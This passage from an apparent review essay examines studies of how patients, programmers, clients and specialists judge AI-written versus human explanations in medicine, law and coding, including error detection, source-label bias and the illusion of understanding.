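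In the third experiment, the researchers told 100 people that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor assisted by AI, whatever their true source. People rated high-accuracy GPT-3 answers 4.55 for trustworthiness when told a doctor had written them and 4.10 with either of the other labels. The label made almost no difference to whether people judged these answers valid (95% or 96% for each label), and it did not significantly affect trust in low-accuracy answers.

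Shekar and colleagues infer that an answer needs both high accuracy and a doctor's name to gain this extra trust, but their experiment is too small to establish that. It tested eight questions on each of three kinds of answer, and two of the 24 tests were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. An effect may also be the same size for two kinds of answer even if it is significant for only one of them.

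A larger experiment, *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025), had 846 people choose between human and model answers to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow. They generally preferred the models' answers. Showing them the source of each answer raised the odds of choosing the human one by about 12%, and the shift was larger among people who could program. The analysis grouped respondents by gender to estimate its margins of error, which leaves too few groups for those margins to be reliable.

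The experiment did not measure correctness, and participants spent only about 80 seconds on each pair of answers. A typical pair had more than 500 words, so many participants probably skimmed. They may have preferred the model's answers because they looked fuller.

Labels also affect how people judge emotional support. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes nine studies with 6,282 participants, who found the same AI-written replies more empathic when they believed a person had written them.

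### Programmers reading ChatGPT

Programmers, unlike patients, can often test an answer before relying on it. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, studied how much this helps. They first had the free version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, answer 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. They checked each answer sentence by sentence against the accepted human answer, documentation and other sources, and found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information.

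The most common problem was a misunderstanding of the question, which affected 54% of the incorrect answers. In one case, the upload area of a web page wasn't working because a field in the page's code needed a suitable identifier, but ChatGPT discussed file paths and other unrelated matters. An answer like this can contain many true statements and still fail to explain the fault. The 52% figure includes every answer with at least one error. Kabir and colleagues used the accepted human answers as a standard and did not count the errors in them, so the figure doesn't measure how much worse ChatGPT was than people.

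Twelve programmers then judged answers to eight of the questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. Seven were graduate students, four were undergraduates and one was a professional software engineer. They had three to eight years of programming experience. Eight called themselves proficient, three competent and one a beginner, and none claimed to be an expert.

For each question, the participants saw ChatGPT's answer and a human one in the same format and in random order. They could run code and search the web, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each participant got through about five questions in 20 minutes.

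The programmers rated the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.21, so they noticed many of the errors. They still preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. The 39% figure is less than half the rate at which the public accepted GPT-3's low-accuracy medical answers. The programmers knew more about their subject, but they also had tools for checking and a second answer to compare, and the study can't separate the effects of these advantages.

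Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were incorrect. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been incorrect if they had ignored correctness when choosing. Participants chose ChatGPT in about 20 of the 56 pairs of answers. The difference between 77% and 63% is therefore about three choices, which could easily be chance rather than a preference for incorrect answers.

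### How they noticed errors

Ten of the twelve participants said they had looked for flaws in the reasoning. Seven searched for unfamiliar terms or read documentation, four compared the two answers, and all twelve tested code from at least one answer. According to Kabir and colleagues, users often missed errors when checking would have meant running a program in a full development environment or reading long documentation.

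When asked why they had missed an error, seven participants mentioned ChatGPT's thorough and readable explanations. One said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between overlooking errors and familiarity with the topic, but a study this small could easily miss one. Participants also rated their own familiarity and could skip questions they didn't know, which would have hidden some of the effect. Several years of programming experience were not enough to catch every error, but knowing the topic may still make a difference.

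The participants also identified ChatGPT's answer correctly 81% of the time, from cues such as its formal language, structure and length. Their preferences may therefore partly reflect what they already thought of ChatGPT, even though the answers were unlabeled.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, ran a larger test with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result meets a requirement. Each participant judged ten assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, some with a short explanation in plain English.

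One assertion was for a function that reports whether a list contains two numbers closer together than a given threshold. The assertion compared only numbers with different values, so it ignored pairs of identical numbers, whose distance is zero. A programmer could see that the line compares distances with the threshold and miss this error.

Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They approved the other 51%, so $s-f$ was 0.23. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Adding an explanation did not improve their judgments overall. A poor explanation made them less accurate than a good one did, and more confident than no explanation did (4.25 compared with 3.99). In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud, and they often compared parts of the assertion with the function's description. This is a sensible way to notice a missing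 requirement, but it can miss one that is present but subtly wrong.

Current coding assistants make fewer mistakes. *Between the Commits* (2026) examines what Codex and Claude told a developer while they built a program, and finds errors in roughly one response in four or five. About 6% of their checkable factual claims contained errors. An AI system made these judgments, and human checkers agreed with it 93% to 98% of the time, depending on the kind of claim. These responses came from long working sessions, while the earlier 52% came from answers to single forum questions, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

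### Legal advice that nobody checked

People usually can't test legal advice before acting on it. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, wrote 18 requests for help with UK traffic, planning and property law, based on questions from an online forum. ChatGPT-4o answered all 18, and three lawyers each answered the requests in one area. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9.

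Fifty people who didn't know the source rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' advice 6.74. A second experiment with 78 people produced a similar result, 7.08 against 6.82. Another 50 people knew who had written each piece of advice, and their ratings of ChatGPT (7.42) and the lawyers (7.30) did not differ significantly. This suggests that naming the source helps the lawyers, although the statistical evidence that it changed people's preference is weak.

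In a third experiment, 110 participants told the two kinds of text apart somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. People in the first two experiments may therefore have suspected who wrote what.

People preferred ChatGPT's advice even though it was shorter and harder to read than the lawyers'. It averaged 124 words to the lawyers' 170, and scored 72 to their 57 on the Lix scale, where higher scores mean harder text. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. That would fit the earlier experiments in which jargon made explanations more satisfying, but the researchers did not vary complexity separately from tone or content.

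A simpler explanation may be that ChatGPT recommends getting professional help in all three examples printed in the paper, while only one of the lawyers' answers does. People can reasonably feel confident about acting on advice to consult a solicitor, even if they are unsure about the rest of the answer.

Schneiders and colleagues did not have anyone assess whether the advice was correct, so the preference for ChatGPT is not evidence that people were drawn to errors. However, the printed answers sometimes conflict. In one case, the council had refused a client permission to build a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying with the council, but the lawyer wrote that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area.

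In another case, the client said that a parent had broken "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT used this name and explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer assumed that the client meant section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which makes it an offence to break a local traffic order. A client who supplied the wrong name is unlikely to notice when a chatbot repeats it. Participants saw only one answer to each request, so they couldn't spot such conflicts by comparing ChatGPT's answer with the lawyer's.

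### What a legal answer's style reveals

Studies that checked legal answers suggest that a client can learn little about whether an answer is correct from its style or relevance. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examiners praised their style and language but gave every model zero points for its use of legal provisions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds almost no correlation (0.08) between how relevant an answer is to the question and whether it is correct. Nearly all the answers were relevant, so relevance would give a client little help in telling which were correct.

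A chatbot's stated confidence can mislead too. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested chatbots on Indian contract law and counted wrong verdicts given with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10. This high-confidence error rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. High confidence is evidently a much better sign of a correct verdict from some chatbots than from others, but a client who uses only one cannot find that out.

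Clients who prefer a newer model's legal advice may be right to do so. Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) describes an experiment in which law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' answers 75% of the time. According to ThePrint, 16 professors of contract law judged 2,918 pairs of answers from colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, and chose the one they would rather give a student. Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* reports that they flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12% of the human ones as potentially misleading or harmful. These judges knew the subject, though teaching contract law is different from advising someone about a fence.

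### Missing information in newer answers

Models have also improved in medicine. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that people often judged AI answers more complete or helpful than physicians' answers, and that clinicians generally found no major harmful errors.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examines the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, using criteria written by physicians. On a general check, 93.4% of the overviews contained no factual errors. But they earned only 38.2% of the available points, and 89% of the accuracy points they lost were for missing content rather than false statements. The overviews also contained the specific, potentially harmful error that physicians had anticipated in one in five of the cases where they had anticipated one.

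Shekar and colleagues asked patients whether GPT-3's answers were valid. Asking patients the same question about an overview would rarely reveal such omissions, because noticing them takes medical knowledge.

Physicians have that knowledge, but a convincing presentation can still sway them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a model's help. They resisted the model's incorrect advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. Citations also raised the rate at which they adopted correct advice, from 34% to 77%. Even so, the model's help raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

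## Errors, disagreement and bias among specialists

Most of the studies described so far count an explanation as wrong when a specialist says it is. If specialists overlook errors, these labels will be wrong, and so will any false approval rate calculated from them. Cecil and Freedman had several groups check the same chatbot answers, so their results show how much a single specialist can miss.

### A first check that missed most errors

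The 541 answers were about cystic fibrosis and infectious diseases in children. Two fairly small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, wrote 401 of them, and GPT-4.1, instructed to insert a factual error, wrote the other 140. Twenty first-round raters looked for errors, and GPT-5 then looked for more. Two groups of adjudicators judged the 834 suspect sections. The 21 general practitioners earned $130 an hour and relied on what they already knew. The 156 fact-checkers earned about $30 an hour and had to look for a published source.

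In 70% of comparisons between a first-round rater and a medical expert, the expert saw an error where the rater had seen none. The opposite happened in fewer than 3%.

The 70% overstates how often raters miss something, because the adjudicated sections are not a random sample. The first-round raters had disagreed about 402 of them, and GPT-5 alone had flagged another 389. The selection left out about 1,300 sections with factual claims, nearly all of which the raters and GPT-5 had passed. If the experts had reviewed and passed those too, the 70% would fall to about 27%.

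A better measure is the share of known errors that each group caught. Cecil and Freedman calculated it separately for raters with different backgrounds:

| Who looked for errors | Errors caught, according to medical experts | Errors caught, according to fact-checkers | Flags that medical experts confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (6 people) | 37% | 35% | 90% |
| Students in medical training (6 people) | 22% | 23% | 89% |
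| Medical professionals (8 people) | 12% | 11% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 80% | 90% |

The medical professionals caught the fewest errors. In the earlier notation, their false-approval rate $f$ was about 0.88.

The most plausible explanation for the gap is that looking things up helped more than a medical background did. Medical training is unlikely to have made the professionals worse at the task, but they could rely on memory, while the AI researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer. The groups also judged different sections, which were not assigned at random, and one or two careless raters could change the result for a group of eight. Searching the web may have helped raters notice false citations, but this explains little of the gap, because citation problems came up in 29% of the AI researchers' comments and 21% of the professionals'.

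GPT-5 caught far more errors than any group of people, but it found no error in about 173 of the 834 sections where medical experts found one. These scores somewhat favour GPT-5, as noted earlier. In nine new runs, whose flags were not used to choose the sections, it typically caught 67% of the errors that medical experts had confirmed, and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 59%.

They then tried the method on MedExpert, a collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health in which experts had already marked errors. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that those experts had left unmarked, and new medical adjudicators found errors in 51 of them. Some of the errors were trivial, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, but a claim about how much bleeding is normal afterwards could have been harmful. The original experts had also marked 59 sections that GPT-5 had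 not flagged, and the adjudicators confirmed errors in 32 of them.

### How far to trust the adjudicators

The medical experts' alpha was only 0.05 despite 81% agreement, because most of their verdicts were "error". The procedure may have encouraged this. The form stated that some reviewers had noticed problems. The experts reported an error in 65% of their initial verdicts, and in another 20% only after reading the comments from the raters and GPT-5. At that point, they had to judge the section "Assuming the comments are correct". The expert who changed the verdict on ulcerative colitis had clearly been persuaded, but others may have recorded an error only because they had to accept the comment.

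The first-round raters caught 20% of the errors according to the fact-checkers' verdicts and 21% according to the medical experts' verdicts. The fact-checkers had to look for evidence, so the finding that raters missed most errors doesn't depend entirely on experts accepting other people's comments.

The fact-checkers and medical experts agreed only 73% of the time. One chatbot answer claimed that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. A fact-checker found no evidence for this and treated it as made up, while a medical expert saw nothing wrong with it. Failing to find a source is weak evidence that a claim is false, especially when the person searching doesn't know the field.

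Raters can reach the same verdict while disagreeing about a specific claim. Another answer said that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the usual calories. A fact-checker found a children's hospital document that put the extra need for many teenagers at 30–50%, while the medical expert wrote that many children do need two to three times the usual amount. Both recorded a major error because the section contained other mistakes, such as describing a drink marketed to people with diabetes as a cystic fibrosis formula.

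Some of the errors that the first-round raters "missed" were ones they hadn't been asked to find. The researchers had told them they didn't need to verify references, and omissions were not on their list of section-level errors. The adjudicators, however, read comments about both. Among the sections that medical experts considered wrong, 21% had a comment about a citation and 22% had one about missing information. Clearer instructions could remove this source of disagreement without requiring more expertise.

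Adjudication works best when a dispute has an answer that someone can look up. Its results would be easier to trust if adjudicators committed to a verdict before reading any objections and also judged some sections that nobody had flagged.

### Errors that nobody thinks to look for

Specialists can miss errors in a subject they know thoroughly because they don't check for them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had ten scientists each choose three of their own papers and write twelve questions about them for Mixtral to answer. The scientists first said aloud what they thought was wrong with the answers. They then assessed the answers using a list of 34 questions, based on a schema of 20 kinds of error that the researchers drew up from 68 earlier answers.

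Without the list, all ten scientists noticed that Mixtral had misinterpreted something in a paper, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Only one noticed an invented citation detail, apparently by chance, because it involved that scientist's own name. With the list, eight found citation errors, including made-up authors, titles and page numbers.

Checking an author's name takes no scientific knowledge. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists either did not know that models often invent citations or found checking them too much work in a two-hour session. Other errors did take scientific knowledge to catch. When asked what a diffractive optic is, Mixtral described a device that changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. One scientist objected that such a device works by diffraction, as its name implies, a fact that a general checklist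 would not have supplied.

The list always came second, so the scientists might have found some of the extra errors just by looking again. But most of the improvement was in citations, which suggests that the list itself helped. Nobody counted the errors independently, so it is impossible to tell how many the scientists still missed or how many of their objections were mistaken.

The scientists found the 34 questions tiring. A shorter list of things that people tend to forget might be more useful, since the scientists hardly needed reminding to look for misinterpretations.

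### Whole answers or single sentences

Another way to direct raters' attention is to show them one sentence at a time. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six physicians and 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app. Each question had three answers, one each from a doctor, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The physicians rated both whole answers and individual sentences, up to six per answer.

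Three physicians rated every answer on whether it was consistent with current medical knowledge (correctness), addressed the question (relevance) and explained risks. Each physician later rated six of the answers again.

| Criterion | Agreement between physicians (kappa): whole answer | Agreement between physicians (kappa): by sentence | Agreement with own earlier rating: whole answer | Agreement with own earlier rating: by sentence |
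|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 | 97% | 86% |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 | 86% | 64% |
| Explains risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 | 47% | 67% |

The ranges reflect two ways of combining the sentence ratings. Judging single sentences improved agreement on correctness but greatly reduced agreement on relevance, probably because a sentence can look irrelevant when it is only one step in a longer answer. The physicians were least consistent about risks. When they rated whole answers a second time, they gave the same verdict on risks in only about 17 of 36 cases. To judge whether an answer explains the risks, a physician has to think of risks the answer doesn't mention, and may think of different ones each time.

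These kappas are not comparable with most of the earlier agreement statistics. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, regardless of how often raters use each category. By this measure, agreement among the medical adjudicators in Cecil and Freedman's study would be 0.61 instead of 0.05.

The high agreement on correctness may also be weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average sentence-level score for correctness was between 0.93 and 0.99 for all three sources, so the physicians mostly agreed that sentences were correct. Cecil and Freedman's first-round raters also agreed on most sections but missed most of the errors. Without a separate check of the answers, we can't tell whether the physicians in the CQA-EVAL study missed errors too.

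The format also changed which answers looked best. When the physicians judged whole answers, the doctors' answers scored 0.78 for correctness, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. The doctors' score rose to 0.99 when the physicians judged each sentence separately. The doctors' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that length and style raised the models' scores. If so, surface qualities can sway specialists too. But the physicians may instead have marked down the short answers for omissions, which ratings of single sentences would not reflect.

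Judging sentence by sentence took almost twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Bologna and colleagues recommend rating only three sentences, because the scores correlated above 0.8 with scores based on six. Some of that correlation is automatic, since the three sentences were among the six. Sampling can save money when researchers only want a model's average score. It is much less suitable for deciding whether a particular explanation is safe. If one sentence out of eight is wrong, a random sample of three will include it only 38% of the time.

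### Missing information and real disagreement

More time and better checklists will not help if specialists disagree about the subject itself. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots. The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a written criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

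Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between individuals accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion accounted for another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was random.

Other physicians had labelled some of the questions by whether they involved uncertainty. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked necessary information. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where medicine had no settled answer, almost the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). Researchers may therefore be able to reduce disagreement by giving raters more complete questions, for example by including the patient's age and current treatment. The improvement would probably be modest,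 because these labels explained only about 3% of the variation.

The physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, and two physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that an answer admits uncertainty. Their ratings therefore don't show that physicians rarely disagree about medicine. Reliable sources differ, for example, on how long the flu virus survives on surfaces, a simple case of real disagreement mentioned in Cecil and Freedman's instructions. Adjudication can't settle such a question, only replace two opinions with a third, so recording that the claim is disputed is more informative.

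Borgohain and Mariathas also could not tell how much of the disagreement came from carelessness, because no physician judged the same case twice. The repeated ratings in the CQA-EVAL study suggest that carelessness could be considerable for some criteria, though they cover very few answers. Averaging several verdicts would reduce this random variation, but not errors caused by a knowledge gap that all the physicians share.

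Narrow specialism could produce such a gap. Cecil and Freedman's medical adjudicators were general practitioners, but many of the questions were about cystic fibrosis, which specialist teams usually treat. In 12% of their initial verdicts, they said they would need to do research before judging the section. Some of the six physicians in the CQA-EVAL study worked in pathology, radiology and surgery, although the questions were about general primary care.

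Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less when judging cases in their own specialty. However, they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had judged, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Until there is a better test, it seems sensible to match raters to the subject as closely as possible and to give them time to look things up.

Specialists may also agree on the facts but want different things from an explanation. Some of the scientists who judged Mixtral wanted full technical detail, while others found it wordy. Some appreciated being told that the model couldn't answer, while others found this frustrating. A second pass would do little to reduce this kind of disagreement, because nobody has overlooked anything, but researchers can reduce it by deciding who the explanation is for and telling the raters.

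### Guessing who wrote the answer

Knowing who wrote an answer may affect how specialists rate it. In the study described earlier, physicians who knew that GPT-3 had written some medical answers rated them below doctors' answers, while a different group who didn't know the source rated the two sets of answers with no significant difference.

Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, asked 43 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists to rate advice from a newspaper column and advice that GPT-4 had written for the same readers. The clinicians guessed the author correctly only 45% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. They rated the advice's scientific quality 3.75 out of 5 when they believed an expert had written it and 2.93 when they believed AI had. The advice GPT-4 had actually written scored 3.46 and the experts' advice 3.21,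 a difference that could be due to chance.

Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias in favour of experts. The clinicians may instead have inferred the source from the quality of the advice, assuming that good advice came from a person and poor advice from a machine. Researchers need to assign the source labels themselves to distinguish these explanations.

Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, had 145 second-year medical students, who were still far from being specialists, answer 40 practice exam questions. A lecturer had written half of the questions and ChatGPT the other half, and half of each set carried the wrong label. The students rated the wording lower when the label named ChatGPT, whoever had written the question, and the actual author made no significant difference to these ratings. But each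 question had the same label for every student, and the questions labelled as ChatGPT's seem to have come second, so differences between the questions or tiredness may have contributed to the lower ratings.

Using a model judge would not necessarily remove this prejudice. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports an experiment on literary writing in which authorship labels shifted people's choices towards supposedly human work by 13.7 percentage points and models' choices by 34.3 points.

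Hiding the source is an easy way to limit this bias. Raters will still guess, but if their guesses are no better than chance, their prejudice should affect human and AI answers about equally, making the ratings noisier without favouring either side. This fails when raters can recognise the author from the text. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the earlier study of questions about drug treatment, all three evaluators, who were also co-authors, could reliably tell which answers were ChatGPT's, although the study was formally blinded.

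Researchers can make it harder for raters to recognize who or what wrote an answer by removing clues. Franke Föyen and colleagues deleted bullet points and other signs of AI writing. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) showed all answers in the same layout and based its main analysis on versions without citations, because the choice and style of citations can reveal which system wrote an answer. But citations also help raters check whether an answer is true, so removing them may both reduce prejudice and let more errors through.

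## What non-specialists can measure: clarity, learning and decisions

People usually ask for an explanation because they don't know the subject. A specialist can check whether the explanation is correct, but can only guess whether such a reader would follow it. A novice, meaning the kind of non-specialist the explanation is for, can find out by reading it. The specialist may fill in a missing step from memory without noticing, while the novice gets stuck.

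The strongest argument for asking novices about clarity is that they need the explanation and specialists don't. Clarity matters to specialists too, as their written reasons in the study by Xu and colleagues showed. Not every non-specialist is a novice, however, and a crowdworker with a chemistry degree is a poor substitute for a twelve-year-old who has asked what an acid is.

### What specialists forget

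The curse of knowledge affects predictions about how fast others learn, as well as estimates of what they already know. Pamela Hinds tested this in 1999 with mobile phones. According to the training company OpenSesame, people predicted how long a beginner would need to learn simple tasks such as saving and erasing a voicemail message, and those with more expertise underestimated the time by more.

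In *Bothered by Abstraction*, Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) had experts and beginners who had just learned the task write instructions for wiring an electronic circuit. The experts' instructions were more abstract, and novices who followed the beginners' instructions did better at the wiring.

In mathematics, knowledge can even lead people to misjudge which of two problems is harder. Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, asked 48 trainee teachers what algebra students find difficult. Those with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve problems expressed in words, but students' results contradict this. For example, if four tickets and a $6 booking fee cost $50 in total, a student can find the price of a ticket by subtracting 6 and dividing by 4, without knowing how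 to solve $4x + 6 = 50$.

Experienced teachers make the same mistake. In *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning* (Nathan and Koedinger, 2000), teachers and education researchers ranked problems by how hard they expected students to find them. Of the 67 teachers, 76% expected equations to be the easiest, but students found them the hardest. In a companion study, Nathan and Koedinger (2000) found that high school teachers made the worst predictions and middle school teachers the best. They suspect that the high school teachers' extensive training in mathematics made their predictions worse. Middle school teachers may also see more beginners, and that experience could matter more than knowing less mathematics.

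*The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* describes four experiments in which people studied trivia questions and repeatedly estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer. Learning the answers made their estimates less accurate, apparently because they lost the clues that had shown them which questions were hard. The paper also cites evidence that warning people about the bias does not reduce it, so telling specialists to read like a beginner may achieve little. *Political polarization* (2023) mentions the same problem outside teaching, in doctors who overestimate what their patients know about medicine and safety inspectors who assume that site supervisors already know best practice.

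A simple model shows how this could distort ratings of clarity. Let $n$ be the share of novices who would understand an explanation and $e$ the share of specialists who would. If a specialist's estimate for novices mixes the two, it is

$$\hat{n} = we + (1-w)n$$

where $w$ measures the strength of the curse. Suppose that 70% of novices would understand explanation A and 40% would understand B, while 95% of specialists would understand either. With $w = 0.6$, specialists estimate 85% for A and 73% for B, so they see a gap of 12 points instead of 30. They still prefer the right explanation. They would prefer the wrong one if B were sufficiently easier than A for specialists, as an equation may be for a mathematician.

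This evidence is indirect because none of these experiments had specialists rate a language model's explanations and then tested whether novices understood them. Specialists do notice some problems with clarity, as the dietitians in Szymanski and colleagues' study did after reading some answers.

### Asking raters about structure

If novices can judge whether an explanation is coherent but not whether it is true, researchers can assign them only the first judgment. Dass, Bowlin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Procedural Skill Explanations via Constrained Generation*, which evaluates Ivy, an AI coach that answers students' questions in an online course on artificial intelligence. Ivy bases its answers on a model of each skill that an expert wrote by hand. One skill is solving a puzzle about ferrying guards and prisoners across a river. In the newest version, the skill model lists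 each permitted move, the safety condition that must hold before it, and the goal it serves.

Four systems each answered 20 questions: the new Ivy, an older Ivy, GPT with access to course transcripts, and GPT alone. All four used GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old by late 2026. One expert per skill judged whether the answers were correct. Other raters judged only whether an answer explained when one step leads to another (causality), linked the steps to a goal (purpose) and divided the problem into parts (decomposition).

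The experts found 65% of the answers from each version of Ivy fully correct, compared with 35% for GPT with transcripts and 15% for GPT alone. To assess the other raters, Dass and colleagues compared their ratings with the experts' views on which kinds of structure each answer should have. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a rater's positive marks that are right with the share of true cases the rater finds. For the new Ivy, F1 was 0.84 for purpose, 0.77 for causality and 0.75 for decomposition.

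Dass and colleagues treat these raters as stand-ins for novices, but the raters were developers on the Ivy team. They knew how such skill models work, although they had not built the one they were rating. Real students might find the structure harder to recognise, and the study didn't test whether that structure helps them learn.

The F1 scores depend on the answers as well as the raters. If an answer should have mentioned a purpose but didn't, a rater who correctly reports that there is none is counted as having missed it. The lower F1 for causality in GPT's answers (about 0.57) may therefore mean that the answers lacked causal structure, not that the raters overlooked it. Going by the published figures, the experts expected causal structure in half of the new Ivy's answers, so someone who reported it in every answer without reading any would have scored 0.67, not far below the developers'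 0.77.

A well-structured answer can also be wrong. The new Ivy scored higher than the old one on all three kinds of structure, but the experts marked four of its 20 answers as incorrect, compared with two for the old version. That difference could easily be due to chance. Only one expert judged whether each answer was correct, and that expert had built the skill model that Ivy was using.

### Feeling informed

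Novices can report whether an explanation felt clear, but they may be wrong about whether they understood it. In a classic study by Rozenblit and Keil (2002), described in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), people rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they had tried to explain the items.

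People often think they understand something better than they do, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that it was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. A later estimate of the effect from two of their studies was about half a standard deviation. Specialists have the illusion too. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, though not how well they could explain everyday devices. A feeling of understanding is therefore weak evidence of actual understanding in both specialists and non-specialists.

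The wording of the question can make this worse. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Someone connecting a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" probably wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. People rate their understanding lower when asked explicitly about the mechanism. A form that asks only whether an explanation was understandable leaves them free to rate how well they know how to use something instead of how well they know how it works.

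In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared how much students felt they had learned with their test scores. In the twelfth week of two introductory physics courses at Harvard, they randomly assigned students to one of two rooms. In one, an instructor gave a polished lecture and solved the example problems while the students listened. In the other, students first tried the same problems in small groups and then received the same solutions. The rooms swapped methods for the next class, which covered a different topic.

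After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. Across 149 students, test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes, but students' ratings of their learning were 0.56 standard deviations lower. A university that chose between the two methods by asking students how much they had learned would have picked the one that led to lower test scores.

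In interviews, 15 of 17 students called the active classes disjointed, and many described frustration and confusion. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took the effort as a sign they were learning badly. Students who agreed that the instructor was "effective at teaching" also felt they had learned more. The researchers treat that answer as a measure of fluency, because students said in interviews that they took the phrase to mean clear, organised and smooth teaching. But a student might also call an instructor effective because the class felt instructive, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

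Students who knew more physics beforehand judged their own learning somewhat more accurately. This complicates the case for using novices as raters, because although they can best report when they are lost, they may be the least accurate at judging how much they have learned.

Later results are mixed. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they learned more from active sessions, perhaps because advanced students are better at judging their own progress. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette in *Lessons in learning* that overall course evaluations rose in the courses Harvard converted to active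 learning. Students may judge a method more accurately after using it for a whole term, but someone who rates a chatbot's explanation has usually just read it for the first time.

### A false explanation that felt just as good

The Harvard students heard correct explanations in both rooms, whereas Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, tested the effect of a false one. They showed each of 149 trainee primary school teachers, most of whom knew little physics, one of two videos about force. Both videos lasted just over two minutes and used the same narrator, pictures and example of a golf ball rolling to a stop. The correct video attributed the stop to friction, while the other presented the common misconception that the ball stops when it has used up the force stored in it.

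The viewers then rated ten statements, including whether the video was scientifically correct, whether they understood force and whether they needed to learn more. Those who saw the false video averaged 1.66 and those who saw the correct one averaged 1.71, on a scale where 1 is the strongest belief in having understood. Given the size of the groups, a true difference of more than about 0.2 is unlikely.

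Their knowledge differed much more. On a scale from 0 to 1, viewers of the correct video scored 0.63 for correct ideas about force, and viewers of the false one scored 0.50. For ideas based on the misconception, where both groups had started at about a third, the scores were 0.35 and 0.65. The misconception fits everyday experience, since things do stop when nobody pushes them. A less intuitive falsehood might have raised more doubts.

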